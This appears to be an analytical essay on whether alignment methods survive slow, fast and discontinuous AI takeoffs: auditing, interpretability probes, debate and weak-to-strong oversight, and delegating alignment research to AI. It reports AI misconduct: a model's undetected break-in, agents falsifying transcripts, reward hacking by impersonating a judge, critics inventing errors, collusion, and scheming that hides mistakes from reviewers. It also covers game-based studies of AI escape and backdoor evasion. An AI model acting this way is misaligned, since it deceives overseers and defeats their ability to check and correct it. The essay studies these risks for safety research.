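Finding the fault can take far longer than all of this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed the break-in because nobody had realised that some other test runs also had internet access. Staff came across those runs in August while preparing material for METR. The seven-month delay is slightly longer than one generation in the slow takeoff and almost six generations in the fast continuous one.

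Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found no other incidents as serious. Automation makes it possible to search far more evidence, but the seven-month delay came from not knowing where to look.

### Does interpretability carry over to new kinds of models?

Interpretability matters most if models learn to behave well only in tests, because it could reveal what they are thinking as well as what they do. Some tools are already useful. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models reward hack, or earn a reward by cheating instead of doing the task. The company built probes, simple detectors that read the model's internal activity, to pick up the signal in real time.

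More ambitious interpretability work has gone less well. Smith and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why Google DeepMind's team moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to solving immediate problems. Henry quotes the team's view that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", especially in large models that act as agents and reason at length. The Hugging Face break-in involved that kind of behaviour. As far as Henry could find, nobody examined the model's internals during the incident, and the outside investigators had no access to the model afterwards. They worked mostly from the agents' transcripts, and METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

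How well a tool works on a new model depends on what it was fitted to. A probe detects a pattern in one model's internals, so developers should check after each large change in training that the pattern still means the same thing. If they have labelled examples of the fault, they can fit a new probe fairly quickly, probably fast enough for a new generation every five weeks. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes a more ambitious tool, an AI trained on a large, varied collection of experiments on another model to answer questions about that model. Unless much of what it learns applies to other models too, developers would have to repeat many of those experiments for every generation.

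A new kind of model could cause bigger problems. Researchers could still fit probes to known examples if it were a neural network with readable internals. But a detailed map of an older model's concepts might be worthless, and nobody would have examples of faults that the older models never had. Any audit that depends on reading a model's reasoning would also fail if the model reasoned without words.

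Models have already moved some way in that direction without a new paradigm. The bumpers essay says its audits should work partly because a model couldn't do much more reasoning without writing it out than models could when the essay was published. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI finds GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted towards present-day safety work partly for this reason. A series of ordinary improvements can therefore weaken several audits at once, even in a slow takeoff.

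### What survives in each scenario

In the slow takeoff, training, auditing and retraining still work for the early generations of models. Companies have time to try a second and third time, to use models in limited ways under monitoring, and to replace audits that models have learned to recognise. This may not hold for the whole five years. The bumpers essay expects both of its bets to become doubtful once models reason much better than people, and hopes that the early systems will have helped to find better methods by then. If training succeeds only rarely, even six-month generations are too short for enough attempts.

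In the fast continuous takeoff, training, auditing and retraining won't work in their present form, because human teams can't finish one round per generation. A redesigned version might work if it used the same proven training data on every model, ran most audits automatically, and let AI search for fixes. It would still be weak against faults that are slow to appear or that nobody has thought to look for. A company could instead hold back each new model until it had finished a full round, but it would have to give up the five-week pace.

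Training, auditing and retraining doesn't work in the discontinuous takeoff, however long the company waits before release. The bumpers essay warns that a model much better than people at reasoning about AI safety might find ways around the bumpers that no human tester would have tried. A probe that still worked might catch a familiar fault such as cheating, but if the model passed every audit, the company couldn't tell whether it was aligned or had found a way to evade the audits.

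## Can weaker overseers supervise much stronger AI systems?

Weaker overseers can probably supervise AI systems slightly stronger than themselves, but there is little evidence that they can supervise much stronger ones in a single step. Methods for supervising stronger systems, usually with help from other AIs, are called scalable oversight. Their success depends much more on how large each increase in capability is than on how quickly the increases come. They could therefore keep working in a fast takeoff made of small steps, where human teams no longer have time to audit and retrain each model, but probably not after a large jump.

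### Debate

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge, human or AI, picks the winner. Winning earns reward in training, so each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that has written a large software change. A second AI objects that one function returns the wrong value. The first defends the function line by line, the second disputes a line that relies on outside code, and they end up disagreeing about which version of that code is installed. A person can check the version without understanding the rest of the program.

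Debate has a weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into parts so difficult that its honest opponent can't find the false part, even if both know there is one. This happened in early experiments without anyone planning it.

Prover-estimator debate tries to fix this by giving the two AIs different jobs. The prover splits its claim into smaller ones, and the estimator estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then challenges one estimate as too high or too low, and they debate that smaller claim in the same way. If the prover has hidden an error that neither AI can find, the estimator can give low probabilities to many of the claims, and the prover can't show that any particular estimate is wrong.

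Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can always win if it can split the problem so that slightly wrong estimates for the parts would not change the conclusion. A correct argument that lacks this stability may lose. They also prove that an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average, using a similar amount of computation, whether or not the split is stable. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from the earlier definition of stability.

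In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger result for the same class of problems. Their guarantee covers every individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Suppose an AI says that two-thirds of the papers on a statistical method support it, and the judge would accept a simple majority. If a majority doesn't support the method, at least a quarter of the papers the AI counts as support don't support it. A critic who checks one of them at random has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing the false claim. But if the AI claims only 50 supporting papers out of 99, a single false one reverses the result, and the critic might have to check all 50 to find it. The new protocol lets the critic win by showing that an argument is this fragile.

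The saving is larger when claims depend on other claims. With 99 parts at each of three levels, the bottom level has about 970,000 claims, but a critic that follows one random path down has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false one. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better unless it uses some knowledge of how human judgement works.

All these proofs assume that the judge answers the smallest questions correctly and that the problem can be split suitably. They also describe the best strategies without showing that training will find them.

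### Amplification and weak-to-strong training

Amplification also splits hard questions into easier ones, but without an opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes it as building a training signal for a hard question from the answers to easier ones. For example, a person judging a long scientific report might ask one AI to check the statistics and another to check the sources, then combine their answers into a verdict. Developers train a model to reach such verdicts directly, then use that model as the assistant for harder questions.

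Splitting a problem into parts helps only if the parts are easy enough to judge and nothing important gets lost between them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that people may be systematically biased even on simple questions, and that an AI working on a small part of a problem may lack information about the goals and constraints that matter for the whole. The proofs about debate do not remove this difficulty, since they assume a correct rule for combining the parts.

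Weak-to-strong training doesn't split the question at all. In the standard experiment, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out, researchers train a small model on correct answers and have it label new examples. They then train a larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. To see how well the student could have done, they train another copy of it on correct answers. The result is the share of the gap that the student closes:

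(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the student 72%, and a copy of the student trained on correct answers 80%, the student has closed 60% of the gap between the supervisor and the copy. A student can beat its supervisor because it may already have the relevant knowledge and need the supervisor's labels only to learn which task people want done. But it also risks learning to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes.

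The proofs here cover much simpler systems than today's models. In *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), the supervisor is a linear image classifier and the student is a two-layer network. Experiments show that the method can easily break. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), students trained on images that differed from the supervisor's training images, for instance because of blur or noise. The student did worse than its supervisor in 11 of 19 cases.

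### Why step size matters more than the calendar

None of the three methods has a built-in time limit, but each gets harder as the capability gap grows. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a student with 7 billion parameters improved more under a supervisor of the same size than under one with 1.5 billion. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) similarly found that models trained on easy problems did not reliably improve on hard ones, and that the results got worse as the difference in difficulty increased.

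In debate and amplification, a stronger model's work may need to be split more times before a weaker judge can check the pieces. In the example with the papers, going from three levels to six would lower the guaranteed chance of catching a lie from 1 in 64 to 1 in 4,096. The judge's work grows much more slowly. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a computation doubles in size, the judge must inspect at most about one more bit of the debate. For a computation with a billion elementary operations, 33 bits are enough. But this result applies to ideal debates, and it doesn't make the debaters' work any easier.

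Debate training takes more steps than ordinary training, so a laboratory racing to release a model every five weeks would be tempted to skip it.

### Oversight at a fixed gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic attempt to measure the effect of the capability gap. They had AI models play four games in which one side tries to deceive or escape the other, which tries to stop it. In Mafia, five villagers look for the killer among them. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a working program and another inspects the code. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company over five simulated months while a monitor tries to contain it, and a third model narrates the results.

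The researchers scored skill with Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A player rated 400 points above a rival is expected to win ten games out of eleven. Each model received one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, based on how often it won in each role. The researchers measured general ability by the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They then fitted curves showing how skill in each role improved with general ability, and used the curves to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against a system rated 400 points higher in general ability.

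| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate's result looks much better than the others, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time. The estimates are also favourable in one respect, because they assume the overseer can cross the gap in whatever number of steps works best. The figures for a 400-point gap are extrapolated, since the models that played the games differed by at most 274 points.

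The curves may be more informative than the percentages. In Debate, stronger models made better judges but not more successful debaters, so oversight improved with general ability. In Backdoor Code, the opponents improved faster than the overseers, mainly because stronger models more often wrote a working backdoor, not because they hid it better.

### One step, three steps or ten

Engels and colleagues also model nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. The whole chain fails if any link fails. In the simplest case, where a point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role, the chance that every link holds is

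[1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400)]^(−n)

D is the total gap in general ability, n is the number of equal steps, and A is the overseer's advantage, which is a model's rating as overseer minus its rating as opponent. The table applies the formula to a gap of 1,000 points, more than three times the range of the models tested.

| Overseer's advantage | One step | Three steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 points | 1% | 3% | 1% |
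| 600 points | 9% | 56% | 58% |
| 1,000 points | 50% | 94% | 95% |

Splitting the capability gap into smaller steps helps a great deal if the game already favours the overseer. With a 600-point advantage, a single step across the whole gap almost always fails, while each of ten smaller steps succeeds about 95% of the time. Five or six steps work best at that advantage, giving the whole chain a 62% chance of success. Beyond that, the added chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller steps. With an advantage of only 200 points, each of ten steps succeeds 64% of the time, so the chain almost always fails. If the overseer has no advantage, splitting the gap only lowers the chance of success.

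The formula doesn't include time, which affects only how soon a failure is likely to come. If each link has a 95% chance of holding, the chance that the whole chain is intact falls to half after about 13 links. That takes about six and a half years if each generation lasts six months, or about 15 months if each lasts five weeks.

The formula also uses the same difficulty for every link, but real links may differ. The jump on AISI's simulated network suggests that two models can be an ordinary step apart in general ability but very far apart in the skill the overseer needs to check.

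### What researchers measured in 2026

Google DeepMind tested something close to one link of such a chain. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge. Before training was a third complete, about 90% of its answers included remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

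Adding a critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy then stayed near that peak. A weaker judge was easier to fool, but letting the solver reply to the critic nearly made up for this. However, critics won almost every debate until the researchers limited the length of their arguments, and they often made up quotations when facing the weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

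Debate also needs debaters that are stronger than the judge, even though too large a gap makes oversight fail. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate improved judgements of code and logic puzzles in three of five pairs of models. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it.

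Debate may help people more reliably than it helps AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41% to 58%, while hearing from a single AI that argued for one answer did not help. Combining several people's votes, giving some more weight than others, raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could have been due to chance.

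These results are encouraging for debate as an aid to human judgement, but 58% is not far above guessing, and each link in a chain of oversight would need to be much more reliable. Developers also can't settle on one format. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that having the AIs work through their disagreement together beat debate by 6.3% with the weakest judge, but did worse than debate when the judges were stronger.

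### Do errors build up along the chain?

If each model passes small mistakes to the next, the last model in the chain could be badly misaligned even though no single step looked alarming. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) gives an example. The researchers repeatedly trained a model to answer as it would have with an extra, harmless hint, and used each new model as the teacher for the next. The first model and the answers it learned from were safe, but its successors became more and more willing to respond to harmful requests.

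The usual reply is to involve people again at every step. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that wherever errors can accumulate, information tied to the intended goal must be added again. It cites evidence that models trained only on other models' output can deteriorate over successive rounds, while models trained on the accumulated human and AI data can limit their errors. Developers could likewise test every overseer on questions that people have carefully answered. This seems a good answer for faults that people can recognise, and the distillation experiment had no separate overseer to catch the drift. But old questions will not reveal new kinds of fault, so people have to keep writing new ones.

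### Shared blind spots and collusion

An overseer will not catch a mistake that it would make itself. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Using an overseer from a different company therefore helps less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of more accurate models are more correlated, which suggests that the problem could get worse during a takeoff.

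People can at least look for shared faults in the weaker model first. *CritICL* (2026) found that small and large models from the same family tend to fail in the same ways. Human reviewers could use the small model's failures to decide where to check the large one. This works best when successive models are similar, so it too depends on small steps between models.

Collusion is worse, because the overseer would see the fault and choose not to report it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says that any safety argument based on AI monitors must account for this. Debate discourages collusion by making one side's gain the other's loss. Kenton and colleagues tested a mild version by instructing both the solver and the critic to mislead a weakened judge. The solver still learned to solve the problems about as accurately as usual, because that was the easier way to win. However,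 the critic kept inventing errors, and the judge did worse. A model that had developed its own goals might not give them up so easily, particularly if its opponent were a copy of itself, but the researchers left that test for future work.

### Are games a good guide to research and strategy?

Most of these experiments use tasks with known answers. Researchers need those answers to tell whether the judge is being fooled, but the tasks that most need oversight don't have known answers. Even Wargames, the closest of the four games to real strategy, relies on an AI narrator to decide who won.

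*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that debate may fail on loosely defined research tasks because nobody has a good way to combine pieces of evidence that depend on each other. Ten experiments might all support a conclusion because they use the same flawed test. A critic could check each one and find nothing wrong, and a majority vote would count them as ten separate reasons.

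Supporters of debate can answer that its newer forms are designed for imprecise judgements, since they reject arguments that depend on getting every detail right. A critic could also attack the assumption that the ten experiments are independent. These points show how debate might handle research, but not that a judge would recognise the better argument. Kenton and colleagues themselves expect that a persuasive but wrong argument may be much harder to tell from a sound one when there is no clear right answer. The existing results are therefore better evidence about checking code and mathematics than about judging a research programme or a plan for dealing with a rival.

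### The human at the start of the chain

Scalable oversight survives in the slow takeoff. Each new model is one ordinary step above its overseer, and people have about six months to test the overseer, write new questions and look for faults it might share with its successor. They can also measure whether the overseer still has an advantage. The Backdoor Code results suggest that this advantage could shrink as models improve, so a chain that works for the first few generations may not work for all ten.

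The fast continuous takeoff has the same ten steps, so the oversight methods survive it too. The main loss is in how much people can review. The same number of reviewers working at the same pace can check only about a fifth as much in a five-week generation as in a six-month one. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) calls the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets the "oversight gap". This gap could widen quickly in a fast takeoff unless AI makes the reviewers much more productive.

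Hurried reviewers may also become worse at the job. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how people who face too many requests come to trust the system too much, approve things by reflex and eventually lose the skills they need to judge them. Reviewers might not notice this decline. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected the results but often missed hidden defects, and those who were good at finding defects felt no more confident than those who were not.

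People would then directly supervise the first link in the chain and check only samples from the later ones. Within a few months, the overseers would be models that other models had approved. Debate makes this less dangerous by reducing each dispute to a small question, but somebody still has to decide which disputes a person should see. The approach keeps most of its value if the laboratory reserves human time for new kinds of questions and pauses when it can't confirm that oversight at a link still works. Otherwise the human at the start of the chain will be vouching for systems that nobody has examined closely.

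Scalable oversight does not survive the discontinuous takeoff. The old model would have to supervise the new one across most of the total capability gap, and in the worked example such supervision succeeds half the time at best. The developer might replace some of the missing intermediate supervisors by training smaller versions of the new system and having each one supervise the next size up. That would work only if the smaller versions had the same new abilities in a weaker form, and if the developer built them before using the full-sized system.

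## Can alignment research be handed to AI systems during a fast takeoff?

AI systems could probably do most of the experimental work in alignment research during a fast takeoff, if the takeoff comes in small steps. It is much less clear whether anyone could trust them with questions that experiments can't settle.

Automated alignment research, in which AI systems do most of the work, is the proposal designed for a fast takeoff. People working without AI would get through only about a fifth as much alignment research per model generation in the fast continuous takeoff as in the slow one. But a fast takeoff would probably happen because AI was doing the research that makes AI more capable, and a laboratory could assign some of those AI researchers to alignment. This proposal would therefore gain researchers in a faster takeoff, which leaves most other proposals with less time.

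### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) describes two competing feedback loops. In the capability loop, more capable AI speeds up the research that makes AI more capable still. In the safety loop, people use AI that is safe to work with to get better at making AI safe, judging how risky the next step is, and holding back when it is too risky. These improvements let them safely use more capable AI, which helps them improve further.

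The safety loop can keep up with the capability loop either by outpacing it or by restraining it. AI systems might speed up safety work by finding a better way to detect deception, or restrain capabilities by designing chips that let rival companies check that both are keeping to an agreed limit. Alignment research is therefore only one use of AI for safety, though Carlsmith considers it the most important.

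One MIRI researcher doubts that a safety loop exists in the same sense as a capability loop. Nothing makes AI naturally as useful for safety as for capabilities, and commercial incentives favour capabilities, so each advance may widen the gap. This is a good reason not to expect the safety loop to run by itself. Carlsmith holds that people have to direct AI labour into it deliberately, which they could still fail to do.

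Carlsmith calls the best time for this work the "sweet spot", when AIs are capable enough to improve safety radically but can't yet take control, given the defences against them. If developers can pause for only a limited time, they should do so then. Pausing earlier would mean less help from AI, while pausing later would mean working with systems that could overpower everyone. Carlsmith admits that the sweet spot may be short, and that people are right to be sceptical of a developer who races towards dangerous capabilities while promising to stop at the last moment.

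### What safe delegation requires

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith aims for AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the top human experts, which is a more modest goal than an aligned superintelligence. Anyone able to build an aligned superintelligence could also build this weaker system, so aiming for it first shouldn't make the problem harder and may make it much easier.

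Delegation can fail even if the AI is good enough at research. People may be unable to tell good work from bad. The AI may be scheming, which means pretending to cooperate while it seeks power. The developer may lack examples of good alignment research to train on, or may not bother to adapt its AI to the job. Even if the developer avoids these problems, it may run out of time or devote too little computing power to the work.

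Carlsmith expects any AI capable of taking control to also be capable of expert alignment research, so someone would probably have access to an AI capable of this research for at least a short time before a disaster. The difficulty would be getting honest, high-quality work out of it.

In November 2026, Christiano gave no single current approach better than even odds of controlling superintelligence. According to Patel, the hope is that AIs will work out the solution during the intelligence explosion. Christiano put the risk that AI takes over within a year closer to 10% than to 1%, and higher if developers go at full speed without precautions that would slow them down.

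A review of *AI for AI safety* objects that Carlsmith's categories describe the debate about delegation well, but not the real difficulties. The objection is partly fair, because a list of possible failures doesn't show which ones are likely. Evidence about what research AI systems can do now is more useful for judging likelihood.

### What AI researchers can do now

OpenAI has measured how often its AI agents finish research tasks that its own staff give them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October the agents completed, without anyone stepping in, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may come from staff choosing more suitable tasks.

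The agents' performance varied widely by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. OpenAI staff also criticised the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said AI had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

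Agents can do much more when people help them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad instruction, under supervision, and some of the ratings behind the figure came from Claude itself.

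Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested something closer to scientific judgement by giving AI models eight open-ended problems in AI research. These included making a model resist adversarial prompts, which matters directly for alignment. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote the code and ran it. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip. They compared the models with the best human attempt on each problem, drawn from 24 experts who had the same budget and the same AI assistant to run their experiments.

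Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as this human baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results did not accelerate in this way and doubled only about every 15 months. So AI has become much quicker at matching an expert's results, but its ability to surpass them is improving much more slowly.

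The experiment did not test the choice of which problem to work on. None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the scientific literature, but neither did any of the human ones, so this is weak evidence that people are better at invention. The AI's weakness at judging results is more worrying. The strongest human researchers measured how much their scores varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance.

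The research group Epoch AI found a similar problem when it gave models tasks from its own work. In one experiment described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra left the models it was studying too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. An AI that made this mistake in alignment research might report that a model was refusing to reveal its goals when it had only been cut off.

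Hong and colleagues found that AI models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that needed judgement. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that scored highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

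These results describe AI shortly before a takeoff or near its beginning. By definition, a takeoff starts with AI that can do most AI research, so many of the skill gaps should close. But the gaps in judgement may close later than those in coding, and a takeoff could begin before they close.

### How much would the work speed up?

AI's effect on alignment research depends mostly on the parts it can't speed up. If a share *a* of the work goes *k* times as fast and the rest goes at the old pace, the whole project speeds up by

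1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)

If a project would take people 100 days and AI can do 95 days' worth of it 30 times as fast, those 95 days shrink to about three. People still need five days for the rest, so the project finishes in about eight days, or 12 times as fast. If AI can speed up only 80 days' worth, the project takes nearly 23 days, which is 4.4 times as fast. People's 20 days of work then take up almost 90% of the time, so making the AI another ten times faster would raise the speed-up only from 4.4 to 4.9.

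In the fast continuous takeoff, alignment research must go about five times as fast as before for each model to get as much of it as in the slow takeoff.

| Share of the work AI speeds up 30 times | Overall speed-up | Alignment work per model, compared with the slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 12.2 | 2.4 times as much |
| 90% | 7.7 | 1.5 times as much |
| 80% | 4.4 | 88% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 39% |

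The break-even share is about 83%. OpenAI's agents are still well short of it on long tasks. If a project consisted entirely of tasks like those in OpenAI's two-to-four-hour group, and AI did 46% of the work instantly while its failures cost nothing, the project would go at most 1.85 times as fast. (This ignores the help that AI gives on tasks it can't finish alone.)

Human checking reduces these speed-ups. If people need a tenth of the original time to check each piece of AI work, that work can be at most ten times as fast, however quick the AI is. The overall speed-up then falls from 12 to about 7 if AI does 95% of the research, and from 4.4 to 3.6 if it does 80%.

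The formula is also too pessimistic in assuming that each part of the work waits for the one before. Carlsmith suggests that AIs could continue their research while people review the earlier work and step in only when they find a problem. This would save a lot of time if problems were rare, but otherwise people would often discover a mistake only after the AIs had built weeks of further research on it.

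### Is alignment research harder to speed up than capabilities research?

If AI could speed up 95% of capabilities research but only 80% of alignment research, capabilities research would go 12 times as fast and alignment research 4.4 times as fast. Alignment researchers would then get 36% as much work done per generation of AI systems as before. Whether this happens depends largely on how easily people can check each kind of work.

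Carlsmith groups research by how people evaluate it. The easiest research to evaluate tries to improve a number, such as how well a model predicts text. Capabilities research has many such numbers, and alignment research has some, like the rate at which a model cheats on its tasks. Ordinary experimental science has less obvious measures of success, but scientists can make predictions and run further experiments. People can evaluate conceptual research, such as philosophy and long-range forecasting, only by thinking and arguing about it, and they have disagreed about those two subjects for a very long time.

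Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about experimental work, which makes up much of alignment research. Capabilities research also depends on interpreting experiments, so an AI that produces persuasive nonsense will slow both kinds of research, and companies have strong commercial reasons to fix that. Some alignment experiments are also quick. In the earlier example, where AIs searched for fixes to ten known faults in a small model, each attempt needed only about half an hour of training. A capabilities team may have to wait weeks for a large training run, so AI could even speed up this part of alignment research more than capabilities research. That advantage would disappear if researchers found that ordinary pretraining produced scheming models, because they would then have to experiment with pretraining itself.

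But alignment research also has a conceptual part, such as working out how a future model might fail and making a safety case, the overall argument that a system is safe enough to use. AI could write this kind of research very quickly because it needs few experiments, but it is also the kind people are worst at checking. Suppose that 70% of alignment research is experimental and AI can speed up 95% of that, but only half of the remaining 30%. AI can then speed up about 82% of all alignment research, making the whole 4.7 times faster, which is slightly too slow for the fast continuous takeoff.

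Alignment research rarely comes with a reliable score, and TasteVal gives a small hint of what happens when success is harder to measure. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so the models had to build their own measures of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be chance, and the comparison is unfair to the AI because the experts had not faced the harder version.

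So AI might speed up alignment research less overall, mainly because of the conceptual part. Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental part first and using it to improve the tools for judging everything else. Automated researchers could, for instance, test thousands of versions of debate and similar checks, or study how well a model's honesty on checkable questions predicts its honesty on others. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building a trustworthy AI researcher won't require a major conceptual advance that experiments can't test. If he is wrong, people would have to make that advance themselves, at human speed, before they could safely delegate much.

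### Wrong results and sabotage

AI systems that do research can cause serious trouble without being hostile. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large collection of AI-written mathematical results. The Rundown AI reports that the next day OpenAI revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. Mathematicians have unusually reliable ways to find mistakes, and this correction was quick. A similar error in the reasoning behind a safety case might go unnoticed until people had relied on the safety case.

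Producing more research doesn't make up for unreliable findings when people can't check them all. Suppose AI researchers produce 1,000 findings in a five-week generation, one in ten of them wrong, and people have time to check 100. If a safety case depends on ten of the unchecked findings, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35%. If one finding in a hundred is wrong, the chance is about 90%. A laboratory in a fast takeoff should therefore be willing to give up a lot of speed for reliability.

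Researchers judge their human colleagues as well as the work, and they usually have good evidence that a colleague is trying to find the truth and not just to impress them. Carlsmith points out that such evidence is harder to get for an AI, so people have to inspect its work more carefully, or learn enough about how AIs generalise to know when to trust them.

A scheming AI would be worse, because it would put its mistakes where reviewers were least likely to look. It could also hold back its best ideas or teach its successor to share its goals. Developers might avoid this by detecting and preventing scheming, or by using AIs that do short, limited tasks and have no long-term goals. Carlsmith also considers using AIs that may be scheming as a last resort, but only for work people can check very thoroughly. Experiments that others can repeat might qualify, but a philosophical argument about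 what makes an AI trustworthy would not. Carlsmith finds this option frightening and would want it to be temporary.

Informed guesses about the risk of scheming vary. Carlsmith considered the AI of 2025 quite unlikely to be scheming, and thinks that if expert-level AI arrives soon, it may be similar enough for the same to be true. One critic of MIRI's *The Problem* put the chance of scheming at about 40% for AI able to do all safety research, if developers made no special effort to prevent it. If the risk is that high, a laboratory couldn't responsibly rely on the AI's conceptual work without much better evidence than it has now.

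### Would more time with human-level AI be enough?

MIRI's leaders doubt that ordinary human researchers can solve alignment, even with AI help. As Carlsmith understands their view, people would first have to enhance human intelligence, which would probably require a long global pause. One critic takes Yudkowsky to believe that even a ten-year pause with help from human-level AI would end in failure. A more sympathetic commenter thought that Yudkowsky would still expect failure but would give people noticeably better odds.

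One reason is that developers might not do the work needed to keep the AI under control for that long. The other is that alignment may require difficult philosophical progress, which companies planning to automate the research do not seem to be on track to make. AI that is good at experiments could produce useful papers throughout those ten years without addressing the central problem.

The critic who put the chance of scheming at 40% replied with an estimate of how much alignment work AIs could do. If a company's AIs did the equivalent of three million years of expert work per year, and a fifth of them worked on alignment, they would do in two months what 10,000 top experts could do in about eight years. If each AI also thought 50 times as fast as a person, it could fit nearly five years of thinking into one five-week generation and 50 years into a one-year takeoff. If the AIs were trustworthy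 even on questions that are hard to check, the critic thought things would probably go well unless takeoff was very fast or alignment was extremely difficult.

These numbers are very uncertain, but they counter the narrower objection that a year is too short for slow, careful thought. They don't help with experiments that have to wait for computing power. A MIRI researcher also objected that the calculation starts with AIs that are already aligned, the same objection raised earlier against Clymer's chain of successors. Methods that work on today's chatbots may fail on an AI capable of open-ended conceptual research.

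The two sides seem to disagree mainly about whether anyone can create the first large workforce of trustworthy AI experts, and less about how much such a workforce could achieve. Doubling the length of the takeoff would help create one only if people used the extra time to find out whether their AI researchers were trustworthy.

### Delegation in the slow, fast and discontinuous takeoffs

Automated alignment research survives in the slow takeoff, where it is least necessary. With six months per generation, people can still do much of the conceptual work and repeat a good sample of the AIs' experiments. They can also give AIs problems that human teams are solving independently and compare the answers. If the sweet spot covers three generations, it lasts a year and a half, which is long enough for people to argue seriously over whether a proposed solution is sound. A model that schemes patiently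 could still fool the researchers, and a laboratory might decide that a slow takeoff gave it no reason to spend much on AI safety research.

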